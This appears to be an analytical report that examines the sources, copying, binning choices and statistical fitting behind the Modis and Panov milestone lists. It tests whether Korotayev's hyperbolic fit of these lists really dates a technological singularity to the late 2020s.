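Modis found some of his material by searching the internet for phrases like "Major Events in the History of" and keeping the chronologies that looked complete and credible. The rest came from books, a museum, an encyclopedia and a private letter.

| List | Subject | Dated entries | Latest event (years before 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan, cosmic calendar | Big Bang to the present | 47 | The present |
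| American Museum of Natural History | Big Bang to Columbus | 20 | 508 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | Life on Earth | 16 | 100,000 |
| University of Arizona website | Life on Earth | 17 | 2 million |
| Paul Boyer, private letter | Big Bang to modern science | 23 | 100 |
| John Barrow and Joseph Silk, magazine article | The universe before humans | 23 | 100,000 |
| Jean Heidmann, *Cosmic Odyssey* | Big Bang to Galileo | 12 | 400 |
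| Symposium in Los Angeles, 1991 | Life on Earth | 18 | 2 million |
| Phillip Tobias, chapter in the symposium volume | Human evolution | 23 | 5,000 |
| David Nelson, University of Memphis | Life on Earth | 22 | 59,000 |
| Göran Burenhult (ed.), *The First Humans* | Primates and human evolution | 23 | 35,000 |
| Chart from *From Lucy to Language* | Human evolution | 14 | 100,000 |
| Modis himself | Big Bang to the internet | 25 | 5 |

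(The last column ignores two entries that read only "Present" and "Us".)

The printed lists add up to 283 dated entries, although Modis gives the total as 302. The lists cover very different stretches of time. The three on human evolution supply 60 entries, more than a fifth of the 283. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, admits that the milestones are unevenly weighted because each specialist concentrated on one field. Sagan's was the only outside list with dates for the whole range.

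The lists cover recorded history thinly. Seven of the thirteen stop before the invention of writing. Excluding entries for the present, the compilation has 28 entries later than 4000 BC: ten from Sagan, nine from Modis, four from Boyer, two each from the museum and Heidmann, and one from Tobias. Some of the resulting milestones still have broad support. The Renaissance, for example, corresponds to entries in five of the lists.

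Only six entries date from after 1600. Four are from Modis's own list, and two are from Boyer, who sent his events without dates, so Modis dated them too. Modis therefore assigned the dates of the 1775, 1900, 1950 and 1995 milestones, and the last two have no other source. He says he added his own list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century.

The dates are hardly controversial, since the transistor and the internet clearly belong to the twentieth century. But one man decided that there were two milestones after 1900, the transistor with nuclear energy and the internet with the human genome. The other twelve lists can't be used to check this choice.

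### Sagan's clock

Sagan, an American astronomer, compressed the history of the universe into a single year in his 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden*, with the Big Bang at the start of 1 January and the present at the end of 31 December. The transcript in the University of Victoria's *The Cosmic Timeline* shows that the calendar gives days and clock times. Modis converted these into years, assuming that the universe is 15 billion years old. On that scale, a day represents 41 million years, an hour 1.7 million years and a second about 475 years.

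Sagan's calendar format partly determines where the events fall. He wrote one entry for each day from 16 to 30 December and one for each of the last ten seconds of the year. The entry for 28 December covers the whole Cretaceous period, including the extinction of the dinosaurs, so Modis's conversion dates their extinction to 120 million years ago instead of 66 million. Modis wrote that Sagan seemed to be reporting on each box in the calendar rather than following the spacing of the events.

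Sagan's list is the only outside one to reach the twentieth century, and its entries are spaced almost evenly from the first Egyptian dynasties onwards. They come 4,800, 4,300, 3,800, 3,400 and 2,900 years ago, and so on down to the Renaissance, 500 years ago. The speed-up after 1500 in the Modis list comes from the entries that Modis and Boyer supplied.

A calendar with steps of 475 years can't list the steam engine and the transistor separately, so its even pace is evidence neither for nor against acceleration. The same is true of *Cosmic Calendar*, a later version by Druyan and Soter, two of Sagan's former co-writers, on a scale of 13.7 billion years. It no longer fills every second, but it still spreads ten entries fairly evenly over the last 14 seconds, or about 6,000 years, with none between the age of Copernicus and the present.

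Druyan and Soter call most of the dates imprecise estimates. They changed the date for the domestication of fire from about 400,000 years ago to about 1.6 million, and the date for the invention of agriculture from 19,000 years ago to about 10,000.

The Modis list keeps Sagan's old date for agriculture. In a popular article of 2003, Modis put the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago. Korotayev took this for a misprint and used the 2002 version, which has agriculture at 11,000 years ago and "techniques for starting fire" at 19,200. But Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, again puts agriculture at 19,200, and Sagan's calendar has it at 11:59:20 p.m., which converts to 19,000 years ago. The only other entry in the thirteen lists between 12,000 and 29,000 years ago is the museum's date for the appearance of anatomically modern humans, 15,000 years ago. This may be a digit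 error, since the *Britannica* has 100,000.

This milestone's position comes mainly from an outdated clock time and a doubtful date for modern humans. Swapping the two names doesn't change Korotayev's fit, because both dates stay in the list. Removing the milestone would change the fit, but it would change t* only slightly because the milestone is so far back.

The milestone of about AD 560 depends on Sagan even more. No other author has an entry between 1,900 and 675 years ago, and Modis's own list goes directly from Christianity to gunpowder. The milestone's name, which combines the invention of zero and decimals with the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, is almost word for word Sagan's entry for 11:59:57 p.m.

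### Copies among the sources

Paul Boyer, an American biochemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1997, included two future milestones in his list, in which humans devastate other species and then disappear, but Modis left these out. Two consecutive entries in Boyer's list, "First humans" and "Widespread use of stone tools", appear in the same words in Sagan's calendar, at 10:30 p.m. and 11 p.m. On the 15-billion-year scale, these times convert to 2.6 and 1.7 million years ago, the dates Modis gave Boyer's entries. Boyer may have borrowed the phrases from Sagan, or Modis may have standardised the wording when he added the dates, but either way the compilation counts one opinion twice.

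The first four entries in the table from the Los Angeles symposium also appear in Sagan, in the same order and in nearly the same words. They are the formation of the Earth, the origin of life on Earth, the "formation of the oldest rocks known on Earth" and the "date of oldest fossils". The dates for the rocks and fossils differ by 100 million years, so whoever borrowed the wording apparently updated those dates. Tobias's list comes from a chapter of the same symposium volume, but it covers a later period and hardly overlaps with the general table.

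The sources did not all copy their dates from one chronology, since their dates for the control of fire differ by a factor of more than five. Burenhult's volume dates it to 230,000 years ago, Sagan to 410,000, Heidmann to 1 million and Tobias to 1.3 million.

Modis acknowledges the overlap. The 2002 appendix notes that the first twelve lists influenced the thirteenth. In the 2006 review, Modis calls his own list a set of guesses and describes both it and Boyer's as "heavily biased" by the other twelve. This is awkward because only these two lists were drawn up to answer Modis's question, which was to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The other authors mostly wanted to give their readers a sense of time.

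Kurzweil nevertheless presented a chart of fifteen lists. Thirteen are in the table above. The fourteenth is by Richard Coren, whose thirteen "critical transitions" Modis had printed in a second appendix. The fifteenth is the canonical list that Modis made by averaging the thirteen lists in the table. Modis objected that Kurzweil had added an average of his existing sources and then claimed fifteen independent ones. In 2012 Modis counted twelve as independent, perhaps excluding Boyer's list, his own and the average. Even twelve is generous, given the borrowed wording in the symposium table.

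The canonical list is also the one that Korotayev fitted to get 2029. Modis made that list from nearly all of the fifteen lists, so the fifteen add no further support for that date.

Modis also wrote that all the data for the graphs in Kurzweil's first chapter came from Modis's own two articles. That can hardly be true of the chart whose source Korotayev was unable to trace, because Kurzweil had published an early version of it in 2001, a year before Modis's first article. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) still uses the timing of a series of milestones, which now runs from fire to artificial intelligence. If such a series agrees with the 2002 list, that mainly shows that Modis still considers the same kinds of events important.

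### Panov's sources

Panov says the older events in his list follow the literature on fossil bacteria and "classic" palaeontology. He says the human events follow the periods used by Igor Diakonoff, a Russian historian of the ancient Near East, and Sergei Kapitza, a Russian physicist whose periods are part of a theory of world population growth.

The references in the English version show how few works carry most of the list:

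| Events in the Panov list | Main references |
|---|---|
| Origin of life, oxygen crisis | Specialist articles |
| Cambrian explosion to the spread of the apes (4 events) | A textbook of vertebrate palaeontology and the *Britannica* |
| Separation of the hominids from the apes | An article on the genus *Homo* and *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Human Evolution* |
| First stone tools to the Upper Palaeolithic (5 events) | *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Human Evolution* |
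| Neolithic revolution to the information revolution (7 events) | Diakonoff's history of humankind (1994) |

Diakonoff is the only reference for the beginning of the Middle Ages, the age of steam and electricity, and the information revolution. In the Russian version, which Korotayev fitted, Panov used neither the Cambridge encyclopedia nor the *Britannica*, but Diakonoff is in both bibliographies. This makes the *Britannica* less important. Panov cites four of its articles, on the lower and upper Palaeozoic, the Mesozoic and the Cenozoic. The most recent event they support is the spread of the apes, more than 20 million years ago.

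Panov's reliance on Diakonoff and Kapitza matters more, because both had already studied the acceleration of history. Panov reports that Diakonoff described an exponential acceleration since the Neolithic and concluded that it was leading to a "singularity of history" in the near future. Kapitza had estimated that each period since the first hominids was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. Panov's own reduction factor is 2.67, and he writes that it confirms the earlier calculations. But anyone who takes the periods of human history from Diakonoff and Kapitza and measures how fast they shrink will get roughly the figure they got, so Panov's result would confirm theirs only if he had divided history without consulting them.

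This also weakens Korotayev's argument that neither compiler could have picked events to suit the hyperbola. The last seven events on Panov's list up to 1950 come from Diakonoff, who did expect the periods to shrink towards a limit. He may, however, have drawn his boundaries on ordinary historical grounds and noticed the acceleration afterwards. Panov also had a good reason for using his work. Diakonoff and Kapitza had each studied a very long stretch of history from a single point of view, so their standards should be more consistent than those of the various specialists Modis used.

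Panov used a set of signs proposed by Nazaretyan to decide what counts as a biospheric revolution. Nazaretyan later cited the result as an independent discovery of the acceleration. Panov's article also cites Snooks and compares Snooks's factor of 3 with Panov's own. To the extent that Panov's list drew on the work of Nazaretyan and Snooks, its agreement with their views is unsurprising.

### The two lists since 4000 BC

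The two lists look much more alike for recorded history than for the older period that Korotayev emphasised. The table uses the midpoints of Panov's date ranges.

| Modis list | Date | Panov list | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing, archaic empires | 2900 BC | First states, writing, legal documents | 3500 BC |
| Democracy, Greeks, Buddha | 440 BC | Empires, Socrates, Buddha | 650 BC |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 560 | End of the Western Roman Empire, spread of Christianity and Islam | 515 |
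| Renaissance, printing, New World | 1460 | Printing, manufacture | 1500 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 1775 | Steam and electricity | 1835 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 1900 | (none) | |
| Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy | 1950 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, global information | 1991 |

Every event in Panov's column is paired with one in Modis's, and only one of Modis's events is left unpaired. In the four oldest pairs, the dates differ by no more than 12% of their distance from the year 2000. As in the deep past, some closeness was bound to occur because Modis's milestones are so tightly spaced. A date placed at random between two neighbouring milestones would typically differ from the nearer one by about 20%. The dates in the four oldest pairs are all closer than that, while the two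 dates for the industrial revolution are further apart.

The names of the events are stronger evidence of a connection. Here, unlike in the deep past, the lists mostly contain the same events, including Buddha, the fall of Rome and the printing press.

The Modis list has 19 milestones before 4000 BC, and the Panov list has 13. Modis's list starts with the Milky Way, and Panov's starts with the origin of life. Between the origin of life and the Cambrian explosion, Modis has two milestones, at 2 billion and 1 billion years ago, while Panov has one, at 1.5 billion. Panov's list has no milestone corresponding to the one Modis places 19,200 years ago.

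The lists thus differ most in the deep past, which has the least effect on the singularity date. For the last few centuries, which largely determine the date, Modis and Panov have nearly the same milestones. Fitting the same kind of curve to each list should therefore give similar dates, even if the compilers never shared a source. The deep past provides some separate evidence that the intervals shrink steadily, but almost none that they reach zero in the 2020s.

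### Shared facts and shared judgement

Two lists can share a date without either being less reliable. Panov dates the end of the dinosaurs to 66 million years ago, and so does the *Britannica* list that Modis used. They agree because geologists have measured the age of the rocks correctly. If Modis and Panov had both looked the figure up in the same book, the agreement would be just as harmless, because they would have found the same number in any other accurate book.

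The dates in the two lists differ often enough to suggest that the compilers looked them up separately, and there is no sign that Panov also used Sagan's calendar. If he had, both lists might have contained the same mistake, a milestone 19,000 years ago, and readers might have taken the match for a discovery about the late Ice Age.

The two compilers' choices of events are harder to separate from each other. Measuring a rock can establish when the dinosaurs died, but not that their extinction belongs on a list of twenty events and the first flowering plants do not. To make such choices, both compilers relied on divisions that scholars had drawn long before. Panov names several milestones after them, including the beginning of the Ancient world, the Middle Ages and the "New Time", the Russian term for the modern period. European historians have long ended antiquity with the fall of Rome, and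 both lists have a milestone within a century or so of it. A historian who started from China or the Americas would have less reason to begin a new age at that time.

The milestone before it probably has a common source too. Panov calls it the revolution of the "Axial time" and cites Karl Jaspers, the German philosopher who argued that thinkers in China, India and Greece had transformed human thought in the same few centuries. Sagan's calendar has an entry that combines Ashokan India, Ch'in China, Periclean Athens and the birth of Buddha. Korotayev adds "Axial Age" in brackets to the corresponding milestone in the Modis list. Sagan may have grouped these civilisations together without reading Jaspers, since the idea had spread well beyond Jaspers's readers.

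The older events similarly follow the geological time scale. Five consecutive milestones in the Panov list are the beginnings of the Palaeozoic, the Mesozoic, the Cenozoic, the Neogene and the Quaternary. Sagan's entries for the second half of December also follow the geological eras and periods, and Modis's other sources use many of the same boundaries. These boundaries are not arbitrary, because geologists placed them at large changes in the fossil record.

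Panov's geological milestones don't all have the same rank. The Palaeozoic, the Mesozoic and the Cenozoic are eras, while the Neogene and the Quaternary are periods, which subdivide eras. After the Quaternary, Panov turns to stone-tool cultures, such as the Acheulean and the Mousterian, which are finer divisions still. Each change of rank shortens the intervals. If he had used only eras, his geological milestones would have stopped 66 million years ago. If he had used periods throughout, he would have had about a dozen boundaries since the Cambrian, most of them some 40 to 60 million years apart, and little acceleration until near the end. Modis found much the same when he looked closely at his own data. He wrote that important events arrived at a "rather constant rate" from around 800 million to 20 million years ago.

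Panov could answer the charge that he copied a geological table by saying that he chose events by Nazaretyan's signs, not by their rank in the table, and that he uses the period names only as labels for events such as the spread of the apes and the appearance of hominids. He dates the beginning of the Quaternary to 4.4 million years ago, when he thinks the hominids separated from the apes, although geologists now put it at 2.6 million. This is a fair defence, but it also means that his standard narrows as the list approaches the present, from all animals to mammals, then apes, then one line of apes. Modis's list narrows in the same way. Someone studying how quickly beetles or grasses were changing would have divided the last 60 million years quite differently.

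Defenders of the lists reply more generally that people agree on the great turning points because those turning points really were great. Writing, printing and the steam engine changed how people lived, and a historian in Moscow may well choose them for the same reasons as an astronomer in the United States. Their agreement does not necessarily mean that one copied the other. If importance is a fact in this sense, choosing the same events weakens the evidence no more than using the same date for the dinosaurs.

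Biologists can measure the importance of the extinctions that separate the geological eras by the share of species lost. For human history, a compiler could use population growth or the energy available per person, and include only events that changed one of these by more than a fixed amount. Neither man used a test like this. Modis assumed that all his milestones were about equally important, which doesn't justify including them.

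Modis concedes that the way events fade from collective memory could by itself explain the pattern in his milestones. In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, he recalls a woman telling him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the internet was.

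The reply also has to cover the milestones the compilers left out, because one extra milestone divides an interval in two. The recent entries agree less than they appear to. Modis has a milestone in 1900 for electricity, radio, cars and modern physics. Panov places electricity with steam in the 1830s and has nothing more until 1950, so they disagree about whether the period that produced the aeroplane and relativity was a turning point. Both have a milestone in the 1990s, but Panov's is mainly the collapse of the Communist bloc and Modis's is the internet and the human genome. Both wrote within about fifteen years of these events, and neither had a later decade to compare them with.

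## How the last few events fix the date

Korotayev's singularity date of 2029 for the Modis list depends on the last two or three entries, which the compilers had the least time to think over. If the date were 2039 instead, his curve would give a 13% longer interval after the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1950. The interval would be 4% longer after the steam engine, 0.2% longer after the invention of writing, and about two millionths of 1% longer after the Cambrian explosion. The curve typically misses an interval by a fifth of its length, so nobody could use writing or the Cambrian explosion to choose between the two dates.

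### The weight of each milestone

Moving t* by a few years changes the logarithm of the expected interval in proportion to 1/(t* − t), where t is the date of the milestone. Least squares adds up squared errors, so a milestone's weight in fixing t* is proportional to 1/(t* − t)². A milestone twice as far from t* has a quarter of the weight. This assumes that C and β are fixed and that a given percentage error is equally likely anywhere on the curve.

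Korotayev doesn't give these weights. They were calculated for this report from his dates, as were the other results below that come from putting milestones into his formula. A pocket calculator is enough to check most of them.

| Milestone | List | Years before the limit | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information revolution, 1950 | Panov | 77 | 84% |
| Steam and electricity, 1835 | Panov | 192 | 14% |
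| Printing, manufacture, 1500 | Panov | 527 | 2% |
| The 16 earlier milestones | Panov | 1,512 or more | 0.3% |
| Transistor, DNA, 1950 | Modis | 79 | 67% |
| Modern physics, 1900 | Modis | 129 | 25% |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | Modis | 254 | 6% |
| Renaissance, 1460 | Modis | 568 | 1% |
| The 22 earlier milestones | Modis | 1,469 or more | 0.3% |

The last entries, 1991 and 1995, have no weight of their own because no later event ends their intervals. They matter because they end the interval that begins in 1950.

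Korotayev estimated C and β from the milestones along with the singularity date. This gives the older milestones some influence, because they help to set the height and slope of the line. The 1950 milestone still has about 69% of the weight in the Panov list and 57% in the Modis list. In the Panov list, moving the origin of life by half a billion years shifts the singularity date by about one year, while moving the collapse of the Communist bloc from 1991 to 1992 shifts it by nearly two years.

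Modis found the same imbalance in his own work, although he fits a bell-shaped curve that has no singularity. In 2025, he wrote that his forecasts depended heavily on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards. By then he had dropped everything before the domestication of fire, mainly because the earlier milestones were too small on his scale to affect the curve. He also used the imbalance to answer the objection about memory, arguing that if only the last five or six centuries matter, people are unlikely to have forgotten any turning point of the highest importance. This is a fair defence of the six entries, but it doesn't support the claim that billions of years of evolution lead to a date in the 2020s.

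Modis could not measure the uncertainty of the milestones with the most weight. In 2002, he estimated the error for each milestone from the spread of dates among his sources. For the last 100 years he had only one entry per milestone, so he "arbitrarily" gave these points the average error.

Korotayev gives no margin of error for either date. The scatter of the intervals around his curves implies a standard error of about 17 years for each, if the misses are unrelated. Panov's own margin was 15 years. In 2012, Modis said that the date implied by the steep curve he rejected could easily be wrong by more than 20 years. With errors of this size, two unrelated lists would typically give dates 15 to 20 years apart even if history followed the law exactly. The two-year gap is therefore smaller than the law alone would lead us to expect, which fits Korotayev's own remark about coincidence.

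### What brings the two dates together

The close agreement between the two dates depends on the last interval. With C and β held at Korotayev's values, least squares gives 2030 for the whole Modis list and 2027 for the whole Panov list, both within a year of his dates. Removing the interval that begins in 1950 leaves the lists as they would have stood that year, and the dates become 2009 for Modis and 2045 for Panov, 36 years apart.

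A simple formula shows what the last interval does. When β is 1, each interval equals (t* − t)/C, so every interval gives its own estimate of the limit:

t* = t + C × interval

Panov's last interval is 41 years, starting in 1950, and 1950 + 1.886 × 41 is 2027, the same as his fitted date. Modis's last interval is 45 years, which gives 2042. The 50 years between his 1900 and 1950 milestones give 2003, and his fitted date falls between the two.

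Since C is close to 2, each estimate of the limit falls after its interval ends, by roughly the length of that interval. Both compilers list a milestone in 1950 and no other until the 1990s, so the last interval puts the limit between the late 2020s and the early 2040s.

This removes one difficulty for the sceptics, who had to explain why the dates fall more than 20 years after the lists were made. Any list with an interval from 1950 to the 1990s will give such a date, whether the gap is there because little happened, because recent events are hard to judge, or because the compiler grouped everything from the hydrogen bomb to the moon landing under one heading.

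### Why the other numbers match

Korotayev also pointed to how close β, C and R² are between the lists, but a wide range of lists would give similar values for all three.

The exponent β is near 1 whenever the milestones are spread fairly evenly over logarithmic time, with about as many between 10,000 and 100,000 years before the limit as between 10 million and 100 million. Either a law of acceleration or Schmidhuber's rule for remembering would produce such a list.

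C depends only weakly on how finely the compiler divides history. A reduction factor of 2 gives C = 2 and requires about 27 milestones to cover the time from the origin of life to 1950. A factor of 3 gives C = 1.5 and requires about 17, while C = 4 would require more than 60. Anyone who lists the twenty or thirty greatest events in the history of life will therefore get a C between 1.5 and a little over 2. Korotayev's values of 1.886 and 2.054 are about what we would expect from the lengths of the lists.

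R² is high partly because the two quantities in the regression come from the same dates. The horizontal axis shows the time from a milestone to the limit, and the vertical axis shows the rate, which is one divided by the time from that milestone to the next. The next milestone has to come before the limit, so an interval can never be longer than the time remaining. The rate must therefore rise as the remaining time shrinks, here from billions of years to less than a century.

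Suppose an invented list covers the same range as Panov's, and each interval uses up a random share, between 20% and 80%, of the time left before the singularity. One interval can then use up four times as large a share as the next. The expected R² is still about 0.99, and β will usually be within 0.03 of 1.

The real lists fit better than that, with an R² of 0.999. Their intervals are more regular than random shares would be, which needs explaining. The law is one possible explanation. Another is that compilers try to choose events of similar importance and merge those that fall close together, which evens out the spacing whatever the underlying history was like.

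R² does not help determine the date. Moving t* for the Panov list by 20 years in either direction and refitting C and β changes R² by only about 0.0001. Modis made a related point against Kurzweil's use of correlation to show that American economic output grew exponentially. He wrote that two straight lines are perfectly correlated even if one is nearly vertical and the other nearly horizontal, though one represents the other very poorly.

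### What earlier observers would have calculated

The formula for a single interval also gives the date people in the past would have found if they had known the milestones up to their own time. Someone living in 1775 could have measured the interval from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, multiplied it by C and added the result to 1460. The table lists the resulting date for every interval since the first states, using Korotayev's values of C.

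| Interval in the Modis list | Limit | Interval in the Panov list | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2900 BC to 440 BC | 2166 | 3500 BC to 650 BC | 1875 |
| 440 BC to 560 | 1611 | 650 BC to 515 | 1547 |
| 560 to 1460 | 2411 | 515 to 1500 | 2373 |
| 1460 to 1775 | 2106 | 1500 to 1835 | 2132 |
| 1775 to 1900 | 2032 | 1835 to 1950 | 2052 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 2003 | (none) | |
| 1950 to 1995 | 2042 | 1950 to 1991 | 2027 |

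The early estimates span more than eight centuries and are sensitive to small changes in the formula. The table uses an exponent of exactly 1, as Korotayev does in his simplified equation. His fitted exponent of 1.01 would move the oldest Panov estimate from 1875 to about 1440. For intervals before recorded history, the method is useless for fixing the date. In the Modis list, the interval after the Cambrian explosion puts the limit 22 million years in the future, and the interval after the first mammals puts it 64 million years in the past.

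Still, the estimates since 2900 BC don't move forward with the observer's date. They fluctuate around an average of 2053 for the Modis list and 2001 for the Panov list, while the observer's date moves from 440 BC to 1995. If milestones had arrived at a steady pace, say every 500 years, each generation would have placed the limit about 500 years ahead of itself, and the estimates would have moved forward with the calendar.

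This counts against Kelly's claim that such a chart always puts the singularity at the moment somebody draws it. Someone in 560 would have been about a thousand years away from the estimated limit, and someone in 1775 about 330 years away. Part of that distance is automatic, because with C near 2 an estimate always falls later than the interval it comes from. But the lack of drift is a real property of the lists, so the shape of the chart alone does not create the date.

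The test is easier for the law to pass than a real forecast would have been, because nobody in 560 had Korotayev's C, although they could have worked out something similar from older intervals. The test also doesn't rule out Schmidhuber's explanation, and neither would any other test that only cuts a modern list short.

Both columns of the table also give dates centuries too early for the interval from classical Greece to the fall of Rome, and centuries too late for the interval from the fall of Rome to the Renaissance. If each list were a separate measurement of a smooth law, we would expect their errors to be in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction. These shared errors are what we would expect if both compilers used the traditional division into antiquity, Middle Ages and modern times. A defender could say that the Middle Ages really were slow, so two accurate lists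 should both show it. Either way, averaging the two lists can't remove the error, because both contain it.

### Milestones since the lists ended

Korotayev's curves also imply dates for the next milestones. After 1995, the curve for the Modis list gives one in about 2012, one in 2020, one in 2024 and one in mid-2026, with the rest crowded into the years before 2029. The curve for the Panov list gives about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2025. By the start of 2026, there should therefore have been three new milestones on the Modis list and four on the Panov list. Integrating the Modis curve over the same period gives five, which is too many because Korotayev's C relates each rate to the date at which an interval begins.

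Whether the milestones in the Modis schedule have arrived depends on how broadly a milestone is defined. If individual advances count, artificial intelligence alone could fill the schedule, with the breakthrough of neural networks in image recognition in 2012, the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and the first models trained to reason at length in 2024. But the 1950 milestone in the Modis list covers developments from nuclear energy to Sputnik. By that standard, the advances in AI since 2012 would make one milestone at most.

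Modis, who has published forecasts for more than twenty years, has changed the year he counts from. His preferred logistic curve of 2002 put the next three milestones at intervals of 38, 45 and 69 years. He first added these successively to 2000 and got 2038, 2083 and 2152. He later counted from 1995, the year of the last milestone, and got 2033, 2078 and 2146.

In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone. He argued that this absence was informative because people had understood the importance of the internet as it spread, and of nuclear energy long before anyone built a reactor. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that the steep curve he had rejected predicted five milestones between 2009 and 2021, and that none had appeared. There had been many small ones, he wrote, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear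 energy". The paper grew out of a 2021 symposium, so he may have written that sentence before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In a separate update, he suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

By 2025 Modis had decided that the emergence of AI had already happened. He now dates it to 2023, following his rule that a milestone is dated to when society began to feel its effects, not to when the discovery was made. For the new list he kept three of his old sources (Sagan, Boyer and himself) and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two of them, along with a physicist and a chemical engineer, each suggested one or two additions.

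His earlier curve had a milestone in 2033 and the next in 2078. He now dates the first of these to 2023, with the arrival of AI, and expects the second between 2050 and 2052. The first date moved by ten years and the second by more than 25, although he had also changed the rest of his data. He now expects the two milestones after that in 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163.

In May 2026, Modis repeated the forecast of a cluster around 2050, probably of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects AI to add more complexity than the internet did and the next cluster to add less. He also remarks that the intervals have recently been shortening more slowly. In his 2025 list, the intervals since the Renaissance are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The interval shrinks by a factor of more than 2.3 at each of the first two steps, but by only 1.25 and 1.6 at the last two.

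### The date after another milestone

Adding AI to the lists would change both of Korotayev's dates. If AI is dated to 2022, the last interval in the Modis list runs 27 years from 1995, and the formula gives 2050. Modis's own date for AI, 2023, gives 2052. In the Panov list, the interval from 1991 to 2023 gives 2051.

The older intervals lower these figures somewhat. Refitting t* to each full list, with a milestone added in 2023 and Korotayev's values of C and β, gives 2044 for the Modis list and 2042 for the Panov list. Both dates are about 15 years later than before but still two years apart. They still agree because the same event was added to both lists. If Korotayev had first done his analysis in 2026, he could have reported an equally close match on a different date.

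Other choices have larger effects. The woman who told Modis to include Facebook would have added a milestone in 2004, when the company was founded. The interval from 1995 would then be nine years, and the limit would fall in about 2013. If nothing since 1995 belongs on the list, the interval is still growing. By the end of 2026 it will be 32 years long, which puts the limit no earlier than about 2060, and each further year without a milestone makes it two years later.

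These results don't refute the law in the form Korotayev defends, since he expects the pace to fall below the curve around now. He would therefore count a late milestone as evidence of the slowdown rather than a reason to refit the date. But he would have to decide which late milestones mark the slowdown and which are ordinary scatter. In the Modis list, the curve already misses the interval from 1900 to 1950 by about 20%, and nobody takes that as a change in the course of evolution.

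The next few decades could show which of the two curves fits better. If AI in 2023 is a milestone and the hyperbola still holds, with its limit moved to 2044, the next milestone should arrive in about 2033. Modis's bell-shaped curve predicts no milestone of comparable importance until about 2050. The comparison will be useful only if someone specifies beforehand what would count as a milestone.

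## Choices made in grouping, dating and fitting the events

Modis had to decide which of several hundred dates belonged together. Panov had to decide which turning points to count, and Korotayev had to choose a version of each list and a way to fit it. All three gave reasons, but other choices would have been just as defensible. Being able to make such choices after seeing the data is called researcher freedom, and it can bias a result even if nobody means to mislead.

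### How much freedom matters

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used this freedom to obtain an impossible result. They played 20 students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. The data were real, but the result came from choices made during the study that psychologists did not normally have to report.

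Simmons and colleagues then simulated thousands of experiments on noise, where a test should find an effect 5% of the time. They allowed an imaginary researcher four common choices: which of two measurements to report, whether to add more participants, whether to control for gender, and whether to drop one of three groups. Each choice alone raised the rate of false findings to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. They blame ambiguity and the wish for a clear result, not malice.

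A researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that the researcher might have run a different, equally reasonable analysis if the data had looked different. In one of their examples, an experiment on extrasensory perception, students correctly guessed the future position of erotic pictures more often than expected by chance. If the students had done worse than chance, the experimenter could have said that arousal had interfered with their powers.

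Analysts' choices have a large effect on results in ordinary research. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report on 457 analysts who reanalysed the data behind 100 published claims, with at least five analysts per claim. Only 34% of the new effect sizes were close to the original, although 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion. Analysts who rated themselves as experts agreed with the original no more often than the others. Claims from observational data were less robust than claims from experiments.

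The analysts in that project all received finished data. Modis and Panov also had to make theirs, which gave them more freedom.

### Modis's time bins

Modis had found that his first, brainstormed list fitted a logistic curve, so he already had a curve in mind when he started grouping the dates from the thirteen source lists.

He counted 302 dates and sorted them into time bins that widen towards the past. He writes that this choice was "not arbitrary", because it became obvious when he plotted the dates with bins of various sizes. He chose the widths so that each bin would catch one cluster, whose peak became a canonical milestone. Choosing bins after looking at the dates is reasonable, but it is the kind of choice that Gelman and Loken describe.

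Such bins tend to space milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each bin is twice as wide as the next more recent one and every bin contains a cluster, the milestones are on average twice as far from the present at each step back, however the events are distributed within the bins. Schmidhuber's imaginary historian produced a similar pattern by habit, whereas here it follows from the bin widths. The source lists still matter because binning can't add milestones to an empty stretch of time, but it can hide how many events a crowded stretch contains.

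For example, the canonical list has a single milestone for the Cambrian explosion, at 430 million years ago, where the source lists have 36 entries dated between 300 and 600 million years ago. These entries include the first fish, land plants, insects and amphibians, and their dates average 434 million years ago. At the recent end of the list, the transistor and the internet have one entry each and count as two milestones.

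If Modis had used finer bins for that period, he might have kept the Cambrian explosion, the first land plants, the first amphibians and the first reptiles as separate milestones. These date to roughly 530, 440, 370 and 330 million years ago, so the intervals between them would be 90, 70 and 40 million years. The next interval, to the first mammals and dinosaurs, would be 120 million years, so the pace would have slowed there. He could equally have used coarser bins for recent events and merged the transistor with the internet.

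### Equal importance and equal errors

Modis's measure of complexity works only if the milestones are about equally important. He argued that this is roughly true of the greatest events, citing the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the events account for four fifths of the effect.

That rule implies the opposite, because if it holds all the way up the ranking, the most important of 28 milestones is about 18 times as important as the least important. Modis also says that a milestone made up of several events with the same date has their combined importance. By that standard, a milestone that includes the first fish, insects and amphibians should be more important than one that includes only the internet and the human genome. He names eleven events between about 800 and 20 million years ago that he considers roughly equally important and evenly spaced, but the canonical list has only five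 milestones in that period.

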